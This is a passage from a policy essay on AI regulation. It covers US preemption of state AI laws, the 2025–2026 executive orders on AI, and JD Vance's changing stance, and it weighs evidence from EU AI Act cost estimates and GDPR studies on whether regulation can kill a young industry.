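Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it after the Senate vote. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, included a moratorium on state laws in a legislative framework, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. He also proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would allow the suspension of federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles. The think tank warned that preemption risked entrenching the industry's power, the opposite of Vance's argument about incumbents. Either side could be right, depending on the rule. A ban on abusive uses of data, for instance, may restrain a large company more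 than a start-up.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the order, says that "excessive State regulation" prevents companies from innovating freely and that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups. It describes Biden's actions as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Vance had used "excessive" and "paralyzing" in Paris and had also worried about start-ups, but the order never mentions him or the speech. These words are common in arguments for deregulation, so the resemblance shows a shared outlook but doesn't show that the drafters borrowed from him.

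The order works through several federal bodies:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed.
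- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The order gives Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of a law that might force models to produce false results.
- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

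Bruce Schneier, a security expert, added a note to *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, on his blog Schneier on Security, saying that Trump had signed an order "banning" state regulation. That overstates the order's effect, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one relies on lawsuits, funding conditions and future legislation. Its exemption for child safety also addresses one of the objections that helped defeat the moratorium.

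The essay, which Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders, is one of the few to answer Vance by name. They do not quote his Paris warning, but they respond to his argument that preemption would stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future by pointing out that Republican states such as Utah and Texas would also lose their AI laws. They also reject the complaint about a patchwork of rules, because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. This is a good answer for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is weaker for start-ups, which the order singles out and the essay does not address.

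### Washington begins to hold back models

The administration moved in a different direction in June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

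Some in the industry felt betrayed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. They had an interest in complaining, but the comparison has some merit, because a company can plan for a statute it has read in advance more easily than for an official's decision to pull a product from the market. Their complaint about Vance's own administration was much like the one he had made about foreign governments in Paris.

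Trump presented this discretion as a strength. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and singled out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Acting against potential harm is the kind of precaution Vance had opposed in Paris.

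On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House set deadlines for it on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of this month, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The administration talked about opportunity instead of safety in Paris but now has a timetable for safety audits, although the accord is much narrower than the EU AI Act and is not legally binding.

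The campaign against state laws conflicts with the interventions of 2026 if the aim was less regulation, but the two are more consistent if the aim was to keep decisions about AI in the White House. Trump's remark about guardrails suggests the latter, although concern about more capable models may also have changed minds in Washington.

### Vance before and after Paris

Vance was suspicious of incumbents before he became vice president. On 11 July 2024, as a senator from Ohio, he attended the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024). He said he was sceptical of AI regulation and thought it would entrench the big technology companies, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). The hearing was about American law, so he did not develop this argument for a European audience.

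Vance returned to the warning on 14 September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind had backed him. Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain. He also told reporters that AI's risks concerned the administration and that "we want to make sure that we regulate smartly". He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any system of rules so that it would "stick". In Paris, he had not asked for a lasting federal system. He also cited the race with China as a reason for care, as R Street had been doing since the day of the Paris speech.

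Within two days, news outlets were reporting that Vance had attacked the companies more harshly on the All-In Podcast. He asked why people at the frontier of AI were saying "we've built Frankenstein" and proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. The Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes the remarks at length. He also complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool while companies desperate to defend themselves could not get the means, and he told developers to supply those means.

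These remarks differ from the Paris speech in two ways. Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei sincere and that Amodei's position was "not about regulatory capture", the use of rules by companies for their own benefit. In Paris he had suspected that motive first. He also told developers to stop if they believed their product was dangerous, whereas in Paris he had worried that regulation would deter them from taking risks. He still opposed a government solution and placed the responsibility on companies. But his administration was not leaving the decision to them, since it had already made Anthropic withdraw two models that summer.

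In the Salon article *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) dismissed this as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trump. Political calculation is plausible, since voters worried about AI can take the Frankenstein remark as a warning and companies can take it as a promise not to regulate. But it would not explain everything, because Vance voiced his distrust of big technology companies long before AI safety became a pressing public issue.

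Around 1 October, Vance compared the excitement over AI and the efforts to regulate it with governments' response to COVID-19, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Many American conservatives regard pandemic restrictions as a damaging overreaction, so he probably meant to warn against acting in a panic. He made the comparison within days of the White House accord, so he still felt that fear leads to bad rules even after the administration had turned towards oversight. He has yet to say which rules he would consider smart.

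## Does the evidence show that regulation can kill a young industry?

Regulation raises companies' costs, and studies of the GDPR found that it also reduced the number of new apps and venture capital investment in Europe, at least for a time. These findings support part of Vance's warning. The evidence that regulation can destroy an industry is much weaker, and none of it comes from AI, because Europe's costliest AI rules do not yet apply.

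### What the warning would have to mean

As Vance worded it, no evidence could refute the warning. If an industry collapsed under a set of rules, he could call the rules excessive, and if it survived, he could say they had not been. The word "could" also makes the warning true if even one such case is conceivable. Testing it requires more specific claims that might turn out to be false. The weakest is that rules raise costs. A stronger claim is that rules reduce the number of new firms and products, or the money invested in them, where the rules apply. The strongest is that rules end an industry.

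A regional law can do a lot of damage in its own region without ending an industry. If a start-up in Berlin cannot afford to comply with the AI Act, it may sell only to Americans, or its investors may back a company in California instead. Europe then loses jobs and tax revenue, but the product still exists. The Act also binds foreign companies that offer AI in Europe, so moving abroad is not a complete escape, but those companies can still launch there late or not at all. Vance warned about the survival of the industry, not Europe's share of it.

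### What the AI Act costs a company

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the Commission estimated the cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk system. Mills names no Commission document, so the assumptions behind the estimate are unclear. Mills does say that the estimate is for systems already subject to product safety and quality-management rules, and that compliance costs more for other systems.

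Renda, Arroyo and colleagues made a fuller calculation for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They listed the tasks that the planned law would require, estimated the time each would take, and checked the results with industry. For an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 a year, and that accuracy and human oversight would be the most expensive items. They expected the total to fall by about 36 per cent by 2025, because firms would do some of the work anyway and would get better at it.

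The larger expense is a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up the system and having one product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year, most of it one full-time employee's salary. For small firms, they assumed that half of most set-up costs was fixed and the other half rose with the number of staff. By their formula, a firm with ten employees and no such system would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year.

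Two invented firms, each with one high-risk system, show how these sums would affect companies of different sizes. The smaller has ten employees and a yearly budget of €1 million. The larger has a budget of €1 billion and an existing quality management system that it only needs to upgrade.

| Estimate | Share of a €1 million budget | Share of a €1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mills: €23,850 to €40,400 per system | 2.4% to 4.0% | 0.002% to 0.004% |
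| Renda and colleagues: quality management and assessment, first year | 18% to 25% | About 0.02% |

On either estimate, Vance was right that compliance costs burden small firms far more than large ones. But a cost of 4 per cent is a nuisance, while a cost of a quarter of the budget could keep a small firm out of the market. Renda and colleagues warned that the cost of quality management could become a barrier to entry and dampen competition, but they expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms, provided the law covered only high-risk systems.

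The example leaves out several things that would change the result. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice, which they found costs €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the revenue a firm loses while it waits for approval. But the final Act lets the makers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance, so they avoid the auditors' fees included in the estimate. It also lets the smallest firms use a simpler form of quality management, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and mid-sized companies. A large company may have dozens of high-risk systems instead of one. Above all, a share of the budget doesn't measure profit, and a firm can afford a high compliance bill if the product sells well.

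The EU AI Act's fines do not favour incumbents in the way its paperwork does. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act burdens American companies most, partly because it ties the largest fines to a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine of 7 per cent would be almost $20 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion a year that its AI business was on course to bring in. That maximum applies only to banned uses, and a company can avoid the fine by obeying the law, but obeying the law does not spare a start-up the expense of compliance.

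Estimates for the whole economy vary even more. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), predicted that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent and cost a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the Commission's study, replied that the €31 billion estimate wrongly applied the main compliance costs to all AI investment, when only about a tenth of AI systems would have to bear them. That is a serious objection to the total, but not to the figure for a single firm, which is close to Renda and colleagues' own upper estimate of €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of such a system out of their calculation because, they said, most AI companies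 already had one.

The European Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost all makers of high-risk systems combined at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. When it proposed the postponement, it added 34 per cent for the cost of complying without technical standards, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). That percentage comes from a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents gave no figure, and staff seem to have counted them as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57 per cent. The Commission had an interest in showing that the delay would save money, but its method probably understated the saving.

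More seriously, all these totals leave out firms that give up on AI because of the expense. Those firms pay nothing to comply, so the total cost of compliance falls as the law deters more of them. Axel Voss (2022), who would later criticise the withdrawal of the liability proposal, asked why the Commission had ignored small firms that would give up in this way. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI because of the expense. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to count the firms, products and investments that never appear.

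### Do rules reduce entry and investment?

The GDPR, which Vance cited in Paris, offers the best evidence. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect in May 2018. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would also reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

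This is a large effect, and it matches Vance's worry about small innovators. But most apps are available worldwide, so it is hard to find a comparable group that the law did not affect. Other changes in 2018, such as Google's efforts to clean up its store, may explain some of the exits. The estimated loss to consumers also excludes any gain in privacy.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) has a clearer comparison. It measures how funding for young technology companies in the EU changed after the GDPR took effect, relative to funding in the United States. An early version, from 2018, found about 18 per cent fewer deals a week in the EU and about 40 per cent less money in the average deal. These are short-run effects, and investors may have paused until they understood the law. Money that went to American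 companies instead would also widen the measured gap without reducing investment worldwide.

There is also direct evidence that the GDPR helped incumbents. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained ground on their rivals. Most of these effects had faded by the end of 2018, but those in advertising persisted.

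Regulation can discourage innovation in firms that it does not yet cover. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties under labour law. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found a sharp drop in the share of innovative firms just below that threshold, apparently because growth would have brought the extra duties. They estimated that the rules lowered innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent. The rules reduced incremental improvements but not more radical inventions, which fits poorly with Vance's warning about a transformative industry.

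None of these findings carries over to AI without adjustment. The GDPR affects almost any app that collects personal data, while the AI Act's strictest duties apply to a minority of AI systems. Many apps are also cheap products from tiny developers, whom even a modest cost can deter, but a company that spends many millions on training a general-purpose model is unlikely to abandon it over a few hundred thousand euros of compliance work. The app study is a better guide to what may happen to small firms that build hiring or credit tools on other companies' models. The French study suggests that such firms might stay out of a listed sensitive area, much as French firms avoid hiring a fiftieth employee.

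No one can yet measure how the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties work in practice. Investors may already be reacting to what they expect, and the postponement prolongs their uncertainty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". If that is correct, the Omnibus delayed any harm to start-ups without preventing much of it.

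### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Europe trailed the United States in AI before any of the AI Act's duties applied. American developers produced 40 of the foundation models (large models that others build on) in a Stanford University count for 2024, against three from Europe, Nagrath reports. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe, according to Nannini. Companies had known about the proposed law since the Commission published it in 2021, so anticipation of it may have contributed to the gap, but a gap this wide must have other causes as well.

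Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, sets out several reasons other than regulation why Europe lags behind the United States in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). European start-ups struggle to raise large sums because the continent's capital markets are shallow and divided. They also have to expand across countries with different languages and laws. Harsh bankruptcy rules punish founders who fail, and Europe attracts less foreign talent than the United States. American companies had the advantage in these areas long before the GDPR. Bradford convincingly explains why Europe would lag even with light regulation, but she does not show that regulation adds nothing to the problem. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed both regulation and structural problems in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Nannini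 quotes him as saying that the EU's stance towards technology companies "hampers innovation", and cites his complaint about fragmented rules.

The success of foreign companies in Europe also supports Bradford's argument. According to Nagrath, American chatbots attract more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. They have to follow the GDPR there too, so the law does not easily explain why they lead their European rivals. Vance could reply, as in his argument about incumbents, that the American companies had grown large enough at home to afford European lawyers by the time they needed them.

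Nannini goes further than Bradford and argues that removing a law can hold back innovation. Without the AI Liability Directive, 27 national liability systems remain, which favours large American firms because they can pay for legal advice in every country more easily than a European start-up can. The point about fragmentation is sound, and American opponents of state AI laws make the same complaint. But the directive set only minimum rules and would have let governments keep laws more favourable to claimants, so it would have narrowed the differences between the 27 systems without removing them. Nannini also relies on legal analysis and does not measure how many firms the differences deter.

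China is the clearest evidence that a young AI industry can thrive under heavy state regulation. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Yet China produced 14 foundation models in 2024, almost five times as many as Europe, and Nagrath writes that the gap in performance with American models is narrowing. This does not show that Europe's rules are harmless, because China's rules are largely about political control, exempt research that does not reach the public, and operate alongside generous state support and barriers to foreign competitors. China's industry might also have grown faster without the rules.

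### Can rules end an industry?

Medical devices are a useful test because the EU tightened its rules for them in 2017 in ways that resemble the AI Act, requiring more evidence, more documentation and outside assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025), its evaluation found that the rules raised safety standards but hampered innovation and left fewer devices available. The EU had to extend the deadlines repeatedly, as it has now done for AI. The sector still has more than 38,000 manufacturers in Europe, nine-tenths of them small or mid-sized. The harm was serious enough for the Commission to propose simpler rules, but it did not come close to destroying the industry. However, an established industry with hospitals as steady customers may survive costs that a new one would not.

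Genetically modified crops are a better example for Vance. The EU stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, when the technology was young, and did not resume until 2004. For most of the time since, European farmers have grown only one, a type of maize, mainly in Spain, while cultivation of modified crops has spread across the Americas. Public hostility and supermarkets' refusal to stock modified food also held the crops back in Europe, but farmers could not have planted them without approval. Regulation can come close to killing a young industry within one region if it withholds permission to sell.

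The AI Act bans only certain uses of AI and at most sets conditions on the rest. There is strong evidence that such conditions raise costs, especially for small firms, and reasonable evidence that they can reduce entry and investment where they apply. How much the AI Act will reduce them is unknown. None of the evidence suggests that such rules could end the AI industry, even in Europe.
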